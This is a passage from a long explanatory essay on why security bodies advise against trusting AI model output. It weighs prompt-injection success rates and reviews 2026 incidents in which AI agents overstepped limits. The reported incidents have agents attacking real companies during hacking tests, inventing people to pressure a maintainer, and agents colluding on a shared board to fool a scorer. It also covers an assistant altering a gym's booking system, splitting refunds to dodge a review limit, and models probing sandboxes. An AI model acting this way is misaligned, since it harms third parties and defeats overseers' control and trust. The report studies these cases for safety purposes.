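2. Competent security bodies tell engineers not to trust the output of any model.
3. So either the models are not aligned, or the advice is excessive.

The conclusion follows if "trust" means the same thing in both premises. Among people who accept the conclusion, admirers of the model remove some checks, while sceptics cite the checks as proof that the laboratories are exaggerating. Few people would explicitly defend the first premise, but MITRE's warning about developers who rely heavily on model alignment suggests that some developers act on it.

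### A well-meaning model and the name O'Brien

Suppose the shop's refund assistant always tries to do what the shop wants. A customer named Sean O'Brien writes in without an order number, so the assistant has to look him up by surname. The model supplies the surname, and the application puts it between quotation marks in a database command.

```
Works:   SELECT id FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Hale'

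Breaks:  SELECT id FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

In SQL, the language of these commands, an apostrophe marks the beginning and end of a piece of text, so the database reads the surname as `O`, treats `Brien'` as part of the command, and returns an error. Sean O'Brien gets no refund, although the model copied his name correctly and nobody attacked the system.

A cleverer model couldn't reliably prevent this. SQL lets a writer double an apostrophe to mark it as part of the text, so the model could output `O''Brien`, which would make the command above work. But if the developers already used a parameterised query, the database would search for a surname with two apostrophes and find no match. The right output depends on code that the model doesn't see. The developers could describe that code in the model's instructions, but it is easier and safer to fix the code. OWASP's advice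 to parameterise queries therefore holds whichever model the shop uses.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a more general argument of this kind. A phishing email, which links to a harmful page, may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The model writing it had no access to the linked page, where the harm is, so it can't distinguish this email from a legitimate one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners. They think their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection.

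A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues against any blanket rule, because some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the system around it. That seems right for the refund assistant. Training can make a model more likely to ignore white text in an email, but it can't teach the model how this shop's application will join a surname to a command.

### A model that nobody can manipulate

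A model that no attacker can influence would ignore the hidden line about a £3,850 refund. But if it scored well in training when it kept refund totals down, it could still tell customers with valid claims that the deadline has passed. Ruth Hale wouldn't get her £38.50, and the shop's check on refund amounts wouldn't help her, because the model would never request a refund.

This model isn't aligned, so it doesn't refute the first premise. But it does rule out revising the premise to say that engineers can trust a model once it resists every attack. A model's aims can be good or bad whether or not anyone can fool it. Sean O'Brien's lookup fails even if the model has good aims and nobody can fool it.

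### Checks on honest people and reliable programs

The second premise is true, but it is less of an accusation than it sounds. A bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer applies the rule to its most honest employees too. The first employee might mistype the account number, believe a forged invoice or steal the money. The second signature helps in all of these cases, so the bank doesn't have to decide which is most likely.

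Well-designed programs also check components that nobody suspects. Many storage systems keep a checksum, a short number computed from the data, and check the data against it on each read, because disks occasionally return altered data.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this reasoning to a case much like the shop's. A human support agent can give out refunds and gift cards. The company has to trust the agent to give them for the right reasons, but some customers falsely claim that a refund never arrived or make threats. The company gives the agent rules and also uses deterministic systems to limit how much a customer can receive and to flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI concludes that a support agent, "human or AI", needs such limits. It advises developers to ask what controls a person in the same job should have, and to build those.

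OpenAI gives this advice about products like its own. According to Fortune (2025), it also wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". So although OpenAI trains its models to resist these attacks, it accepts the reason that security bodies give for their advice.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, combines both positions in a single plan. To defend against misalignment in very capable future systems, it proposes training the model to be aligned, and also using monitoring and access control to limit the harm if that training fails. The second line of defence treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security. The plan would contradict itself if treating a model as untrusted meant declaring it misaligned.

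The comparison with employees has limits. A clerk who hears forty versions of the same false story from one customer will probably become suspicious. But the refund assistant handles each email separately, so an attacker can try forty wordings and needs only one to work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners observe that governance mechanisms designed for people don't always work for autonomous agents. The controls on a human clerk are therefore better seen as a minimum for the assistant.

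The agencies adapt the two-signature rule. They recommend separating agents into roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. They want several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high.

### Sorting the rules by their reasons

A bank's second signature guards against several things at once, so requiring one is little evidence of whether the staff are honest. Much security advice also guards against several things, and is little evidence of whether a model is aligned. A useful test is whether the organization would keep a rule if it knew the model's intentions were perfect.

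Many of the rules apply no matter who writes the text. The shop would need parameterised queries and encoded web pages even if a careful clerk typed everything. It would also still compare each refund with the order record, because clerks get amounts wrong too. The agencies' advice to keep earlier versions of a system, so that operators can go back to one that worked, is also ordinary good practice.

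Other rules guard against manipulation. David C suggests viewing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a program becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to make a request for them. The agencies describe such a case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The agent doesn't need to have bad aims for this to happen, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

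OpenAI looks for such openings where an attacker has both a source and a sink. A source is a way to influence the system, such as an email, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. For the rest, it built Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. A model with perfect intentions would still need this protection, because the attack works by misleading it.

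A smaller set of rules exists mainly because the model itself may misbehave. The agencies name behaviour risks such as misaligned goals and deception, so they want operators to compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions, check its current objectives against an approved baseline, and test whether it can get around monitors and other safeguards.

| Rule | Main reason | If the model's intentions were perfect |
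|---|---|---|
| Send values to the database separately from the command | Anybody's text can break a command | Keep |
| Compare each refund with the order record | Anybody can get an amount wrong | Keep |
| Limit a model that reads a stranger's email to the stranger's own access | The email may contain instructions | Keep |
| Ask the user before private data goes to a third party | An attacker may have misled the model | Keep |
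| Compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions | The model may misrepresent what it does | Relax, unless an attacker could take over the agent |
| Test whether the agent can evade monitoring | The model may try to avoid oversight | Relax, with the same exception |

Some of the most important rules rest on all of these reasons. The shop's £100 limit on automatic refunds reduces the loss from a misread email, a planted instruction or a model with bad aims. Proof that the model has good aims would remove one reason for the limit, but the others might well be enough to keep it. The same is true of the agencies' directive to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so it would be a mistake to read the directive as a judgment about alignment or to expect better alignment alone to make it obsolete.

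### How far good intentions limit harm

The same sorting applies to the harm itself, and it gives an upper limit on how often a model's output does damage:

```
P(harmful output) ≤ P(manipulation) + P(honest error) + P(misaligned conduct)
```

P(manipulation) is the probability of a harmful output that somebody obtained by misleading or redirecting the model. P(misaligned conduct) covers harmful outputs that result from the model's own aims. P(honest error) covers all other harmful outputs, including correct text that the receiving program mishandles, as in Sean O'Brien's case. ("Honest error" is a slightly unfair name for that case, since the error was the developers'.)

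Every harmful output falls under at least one term, because honest error covers whatever the other terms leave out. The sign is ≤ because some outputs fall under two terms, and the sum counts those twice. For example, a planted instruction might ask for a refund that a model with bad aims would have paid anyway.

Shah and colleagues divide the risks in a similar way. In misuse, the user has bad intentions. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and in a mistake, it doesn't know that its output will cause harm. Their misuse category is narrower than manipulation in the formula, because it covers a hostile user but not a stranger whose text reaches the model through someone else's inbox. They also warn that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. Their fourth area, structural risk, arises when many people, organisations and AI systems interact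 and no single one is at fault. The formula has no gaps only because honest error includes whatever its other categories leave out.

Suppose that, for every 10,000 complaint emails, the shop expects at most 8 harmful outputs from manipulation, 20 from honest error and 2 from misaligned conduct. The upper limit is then 30. If a laboratory could prove that the model's intentions were perfect, the limit would fall to 28. If the shop instead made customers log in, and this halved the honest errors, the limit would fall to 20. With different figures, the laboratory's proof could lower the limit by far more, but never by more than the number of harmful outputs expected from misaligned conduct.

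Good intentions probably help with the other terms. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the model to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, which should prevent some mistakes. But a well-meaning model can still misread a number or believe a false story. Evidence about its intentions therefore puts no upper limit on how often either happens, so the shop has to measure errors and successful attacks directly.

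The formula counts all harmful outputs equally, however much damage each one does, and the causes' order of importance can change with the stakes. Shah and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect mistakes to cause such harm much less often than misuse or misalignment, and because standard engineering, such as testing, can reduce the risk further. For a shop that loses £38.50 at a time, mistakes may cost the most.

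Misconduct, unlike error, also need not be random. A model with bad aims might behave well in a thousand small cases and badly in the one that matters, so a low rate of misconduct is less reassuring than a low rate of mistakes with digits. Shah and colleagues suggest "shields" against mistakes by a system that they assume has no bad intentions. These shields verify the safety of the system's actions, which is close to what OWASP means by validating output.

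### Whether a model that strangers can redirect is aligned

A serious objection to this argument is that it separates manipulation from misalignment. If one line of white text can make the shop's assistant work for a thief, it seems odd to say the assistant was aligned with the shop.

In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) makes a scholarly version of the objection, arguing that existing alignment methods are insufficient because attackers can still reliably get unsafe behaviour out of the models. He deliberately defines alignment by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether a language model can have values. On this definition, a model's responses to hostile input count as much as its responses to friendly input.

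He traces this weakness to in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from the text it receives. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, a large model can translate the next sentence without any change to its parameters. The shop relies on this ability when it explains its returns policy to the model in plain English, and an attacker exploits it by sending an email with different instructions. Millière concludes that alignment is hard to achieve without severely reducing what makes the models useful. He was writing about models of the GPT-4 generation, and how easily attackers can redirect current ones would have to be measured. His explanation still agrees with David C's, since both attribute the weakness to how a model processes its whole input.

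*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) likewise treats vulnerability to attack as a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. Anthropic's constitution further supports the objection, because it tells Claude to treat instructions inside an email or a document as information, not as commands it must obey. A Claude model that pays out £3,850 because of an instruction in an email has therefore failed to do what both its developer and the shop intended.

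The usual answer is that robustness, the ability to keep behaving as intended under hostile input, is separate from alignment. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that even aligned AGI (a future system with general intelligence) would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They list robustness among the further measures needed against that risk, which would make little sense if alignment already included it.

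Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, similarly treat how aligned models behave under attack as a further question, which they call "adversarial alignment". They found that specially made images could cause a model to produce toxic text. But their usage isn't entirely consistent, because they also cite early tricks that worked on ChatGPT as examples of models not being perfectly aligned, which is closer to Millière's position.

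Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of manipulation as one. An email might contain a convincing forged note from the shop's manager approving a larger refund. A model that believes the note and pays is still trying to serve the shop, and a loyal clerk could be fooled in the same way. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, this would be a mistake, because the model didn't know it was acting against anyone's wishes.

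Another email might simply tell the model to forget the shop and pay the sender. If the model complies, even though it would answer correctly if asked whether the shop wants this, then its disposition to serve the shop has failed. That is much harder to describe as an honest mistake, and here the objection seems right. It may be hard to tell this failure from an honest mistake, because the only visible result is a request for £3,850.

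For engineering purposes, it is still better to keep robustness separate from alignment. Testers measure robustness by attacking the model, and look for bad aims by watching what it does when nobody is attacking. The two problems also have different remedies. A single score for both could rise because the model had become harder to fool, even while its own conduct was getting worse.

The original argument's first premise is false under each definition of alignment considered here. If alignment includes robustness, evidence of alignment limits two terms of the formula instead of one, but honest error remains. If an aligned model must also never make mistakes, no laboratory claims to have one, and Sean O'Brien's lookup would fail even with such a model, because the model's output was correct.

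### Which rules count against an alignment claim

Security rules that apply regardless of the author have no bearing on whether a model is aligned. Citing parameterised queries as evidence that models are misaligned, or dropping them because of an encouraging system card, misunderstands their purpose.

Whether the rules against manipulation contradict a laboratory's alignment claims depends on what it has claimed. The rules are compatible with a claim about how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it, but they would conflict with a claim that it reliably ignores planted instructions. Anthropic's constitution makes that behaviour an aim. A laboratory that publishes such an aim can't disclaim responsibility for every successful injection, and it has to report how often the model falls short.

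Rules about the model's own conduct do bear on alignment claims. They are based on the judgement that nobody can yet rule out serious misbehaviour, so they would contradict a claim to have ruled it out, but Anthropic makes no such claim. Its constitution gives safety priority over Claude's other values because the company worries that its efforts to give the model good values will fail, and it describes some absolute prohibitions as a backstop in case they do. A model can be "our most aligned model to date" and still misbehave sometimes, so that claim is compatible with every rule in the table.

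The advice could still be excessive in places. If somebody showed that a model's misconduct was rare and mild enough for the task, some of the monitoring for misconduct would no longer be worthwhile. The shop's developers could then reasonably use a laboratory's alignment evidence when deciding whether to keep a monitor that compares the assistant's stated intentions with its actions. That evidence wouldn't justify pasting surnames into database commands, and it would be only part of a case for raising the £100 limit.

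## How well models resist instructions planted in their input

Laboratories publish how often planted instructions succeed against their models. These rates have fallen quickly since 2025 but are still above zero in most tests, even for models aligned with their operators' intentions. A forged instruction that appears to come from the operator can fool such a model, because the model has only text to go on and can't check with the operator in person.

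### The confused deputy

Ordinary programs were confused deputies long before language models existed. In the usual textbook example, a company lets customers use a shared computer to run its compiler, a program that turns written code into software. The compiler has permission to write to the company's billing file because it records each customer's usage there. It also saves a report in whatever file the customer names. One customer names the billing file, and the compiler overwrites everybody's bills. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to do it for them.

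The company's programmers can fix this without making the compiler cleverer. They can have it open the report file with the customer's permissions and the billing file with its own. This works because the compiler receives the two file names separately, so the code can always identify which one came from the customer.

A parameterised query only has to enforce a distinction that the database engine already makes between commands and values. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives a similar example from hardware, where some ARM processors can tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags. In December 2025 he called language models "inherently" confusable because they have no such distinction to enforce, which rules out the same kind of fix. In his view, developers who add defences such as scanning the input for attacks are adding a distinction that the model itself doesn't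 make.

He says that blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" achieves little, because an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. He advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims that it stops injection, and to prefer sellers who understand how their product reduces it. If developers build language models into most applications without planning for injection, he expects a wave of attacks similar to the one that followed the discovery of SQL injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins.

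The argument against guarantees is convincing, but it doesn't establish how often injection succeeds, which has to be measured for each model. A model that receives all its input as a single passage of text can still learn to disregard instructions in emails almost every time. David C writes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

### What developers measured in 2026

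OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports two tests of indirect injection, in which the instructions arrive in third-party material, as they do in the shop's email. In the first test, 0.21% of attacks by OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the earlier figure, for GPT-5.6 Sol, as 3.77%. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against Astra 0.01% of the time.

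The second test used 1,810 attacks from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments while coding, using tools or operating a computer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one large public contest of this kind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. An outside test is valuable because OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, and a model may do better against an attacker it was trained against than against a new one.

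Anthropic also tests its models with Gray Swan's attacks. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, VentureBeat reports unusually detailed results, which Anthropic broke down by setting, number of attempts and safeguards.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |
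| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |

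The 8.5% for Astra and the 2.0% for Opus 5 may not be directly comparable, because Gray Swan collects new attacks in each contest and the two laboratories may have used different sets. Comparisons within one laboratory's results are safer, and both laboratories more than halved the attack success rate from one model to the next.

The rows for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but usually gave way within 200 attempts when operating a graphical interface. The shop's assistant reads emails and calls a payment tool, so the shop could learn very little from a figure for coding.

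Results can also differ widely between related models. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI measured both models the same way, indirect attacks succeeded almost fourteen times as often on Sol as on Astra, although both belong to the GPT-6 generation and resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. A shop that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 should therefore look up the figures for that exact model rather than assume it resists attacks as well as a related one.

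All these results are much better than those researchers reported in 2025. That August, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Two months later, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported attacks that broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

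Much of the improvement since then seems to come from training against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI wanted it because human testers couldn't find weaknesses fast enough and its latest models had reached the top scores on commonly used tests. OpenAI then trains new models to resist the attacks while still completing the legitimate task. Both are necessary because a refund assistant that ignored everything in customers' emails would resist any instructions planted there but couldn't process their requests.

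### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of fooling the refund assistant. One email will probably fail, but emails cost almost nothing to send, so the thief sends a hundred. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 63%.

```
chance that all 100 fail           = 0.99^100      ≈ 37%
chance that at least one succeeds  = 1 − 0.99^100  ≈ 63%
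```

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Lowering *p* increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% | 3% | 19% | 88% |
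| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. By the formula, the chance of at least one success should be 86% within ten attempts and almost 100% within 200, but the measured figure at 200 was 78.6%. The most likely explanation is that almost any attack works in some scenarios and almost none works in others, so repeating an attack in a resistant scenario gains little. When success rates vary this much between scenarios, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the danger.

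But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. If a forged note from the manager fails, the next email can imitate the shop's own system messages. Once a wording works, the thief can reuse or share it. By contrast, if the assistant swaps two digits by accident in one email out of 500, nobody is searching for the emails that cause the error.

A published attack success rate can mean very different things depending on whether it is measured per attempt or over many attempts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the result is excellent. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula gives an attacker with 200 attempts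 a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer should find out which rate a figure reports before relying on it.

The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 acting as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that attacks never succeed. If the true rate were one scenario in 500, a test of this size would still find no successes about 77% of the time.

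The formula also allows a rough comparison of OpenAI's two tests. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts against Astra should succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. The attacks and settings differed, so this isn't proof, but it suggests a shop would be unwise to plan around the lower figure.

### Whether injection is now rare enough to accept

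The best informal evidence that training has worked comes from a case similar to the shop's. Willison describes a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts, which cost $500 in model fees and led Google to suspend the account because of the volume of email. Willison, who had long warned about injection, wrote that this matched his impression that the labs' training was making attacks much harder.

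As the suspended account shows, someone may react to failed attempts, a possibility that the repeated-attempts calculation leaves out. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a developer who watches for failed tool calls may detect one early. If the shop blocked an attacker after ten rejected refund requests, the chance of a success at 1% per attempt would fall from 63% over 100 attempts to about 10%. The attacker could open new mailboxes, but that takes effort, and a success would gain them only the price of a kettle.

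So there is a reasonable case that, for some jobs, injection has become an ordinary business risk like card fraud. The test figures also cover only deliberate attacks. Most of the shop's customers aren't attacking it, so the share of all emails that lead to a manipulated refund should be far lower than the share of attacks that succeed.

The assistant in the email challenge was easier to defend than the shop's refund assistant, though. Its instructions told it never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere on the basis of an email. Those rules could be absolute because no honest correspondent needed any of those things. The shop can't forbid its assistant to issue refunds on the basis of an email, because that is the assistant's job. A thief only has to get it to misjudge whether a complaint deserves £38.50, which doesn't require breaking an obvious rule.

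David C replies to the case for acceptance that the average rate is the wrong measure when a single successful injection would be intolerable. He advises treating injection as a residual risk that somebody has to take responsibility for and manage. If a system's security "cannot tolerate the remaining risk", he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He wrote this before the 2026 results, but his point still applies because they lower the remaining risk without removing it.

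How much the remaining risk matters depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose thieves send the shop 1,000 malicious emails a month and 0.21% of them work, or about two. If ordinary code limits each automatic refund to £100, the shop loses at most about £200 a month, which it can probably afford. But if the assistant can read every customer's name and address and email them to anyone, the same success rate would leak the customer list about twice in the first month, and even one leak can't be undone.

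EchoLeak is a precedent for this kind of leak. Cross describes it as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that an attacker could use to extract data through indirect injection without the user doing anything.

Willison takes much the same position as David C. The email challenge impressed him, but he still wouldn't recommend a production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. By that standard, the shop could let a well-tested model handle small refunds from email, provided that the shop's code enforces the limit. It shouldn't give the same model the ability to send out the customer list, even if the attack success rate fell from 0.21% to 0.02%, because a thief with 1,000 attempts would still have about an 18% chance of getting it.

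## How often models err or overstep with no attacker present

The refund assistant can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. It can make an error, such as swapping two digits in an order number, or take an unsanctioned action, one beyond what its operator allowed. Suppose a customer is owed £150, and the shop's code holds any refund above £100 for a clerk to review. If the assistant sends two refunds of £75 to avoid the wait, the customer gets the right amount, but the assistant has bypassed a limit the shop set on purpose.

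Models make errors often enough that testers can count them in an ordinary test. Most of the public evidence about models taking unauthorized actions comes from a handful of incidents in 2026, nearly all of them during tests of hacking ability.

### Errors in work that people or software rely on

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none of the six met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

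Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a reason to be cautious about using one model to check another's answers, at least when the checker must judge quality and can't look up a fact.

Code is the clearest case of output that other software executes. The coding company Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The score isn't a rate of security flaws, because a maintainer may also reject a change that breaks something or is badly organised, and may accept one with a flaw that nobody noticed. Still, it suggests that even the best models often produce code that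 a careful owner wouldn't run as it stands.

Copying an order number out of an email is far easier than either kind of work, so the shop should expect a much lower error rate. But the shop also handles many more emails than Epoch has tasks. If it received 10,000 complaints a month, one wrong request in 500 would still mean 20 wrong requests a month.

### Overstepping in tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. None of the other five models did it in their 44 runs combined. Anthropic's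 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same figure for Claude Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that, in several cases, only human vigilance had prevented such harm.

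Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during similar exercises. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, and used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with almost the same name, then downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised the system was real.

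In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

The largest incident involved OpenAI agents working on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. OpenAI's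 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted.

| Incident | What the agents were told | Safeguards that were off |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's exercise | To find the protected data. Nobody told them not to deceive people or to limit their use of the internet. | The developers' filters against hacking. Internet access was open on purpose. |
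| Four Claude incidents | To find the protected data in a simulation without internet access. The prompts didn't list which systems were in scope. | Anthropic's filters against hacking. Internet access was open by mistake. |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | To exploit a specified flaw in one program. | The standing instructions, filters and automatic review that protect customers, and the monitoring of agents' reasoning. |

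UK AISI had thought about the missing instructions, but explains that it previously wasn't clear whether models with alignment training needed them. In other words, the testers had relaxed a control partly because they expected the models to behave well.

Impossible tasks are a common factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made it seem that the agent could succeed only by exceeding its brief. But UK AISI says other agents overstepped even with the correct instructions, so bad test design doesn't explain every case.

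### Whether the models knew they were overstepping

An agent that attacks a real company while sincerely believing it is a dummy has made an honest error. Anthropic took a similar view in July, describing its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that account in September because it decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

OpenAI's agents are the easiest to judge. Several wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

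Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the incident and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it, it always acknowledged that it had none. Without a notice forbidding access, the model touched the real system in about 69% of replays. Adding one cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. This looks like carelessness, since the model could recognise that it lacked authorisation when asked who had granted it.

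Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real after only 1% of its actions. Another experiment replayed the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live stopped it from using the planned route.

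Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar view for UK AISI by rebuilding its exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They therefore recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

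That seems right for Mythos 5. A belief can't be the main reason for the model's behaviour if it persists despite almost any evidence and makes no difference to what the model does. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone, so "lying" would be too strong.

Anthropic and UK AISI both had a stake in the result, since Anthropic made the model and UK AISI ran the exercise. UK AISI said it intended to have METR review its incident, and Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of the other four. The OpenAI case already has an outside review, but it was hurried. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI redact non-public information.

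In one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just been reminded to touch only the systems named in the task, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns had passed since the reminder. The shop's returns policy is at the top of the conversation, so after several database lookups it may have less influence on the refund assistant than the developers expect. A limit in the shop's code applies equally to every request, however long the conversation gets.

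### A case from ordinary use

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. UK AISI likewise sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but an incident at an Australian gym suggests a milder version can occur outside them.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allows. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The user had asked only for a booking. The article doesn't name the assistant, mention any disabled safeguard, or report a response from the developer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treated the case as an example of the specification gaming it had warned about in May, and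 asked for human approval, particularly where an agent may affect other users.

Anthropic also has evidence against treating hacking as sharply separate from ordinary work. It gave its models routine software and data engineering tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to probe or break out in 59% of runs, although nobody had asked it to attack anything.

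### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic rebuilt the hacking exercise in simulation and ran it on several generations of Claude, along with the sandbox test.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
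| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

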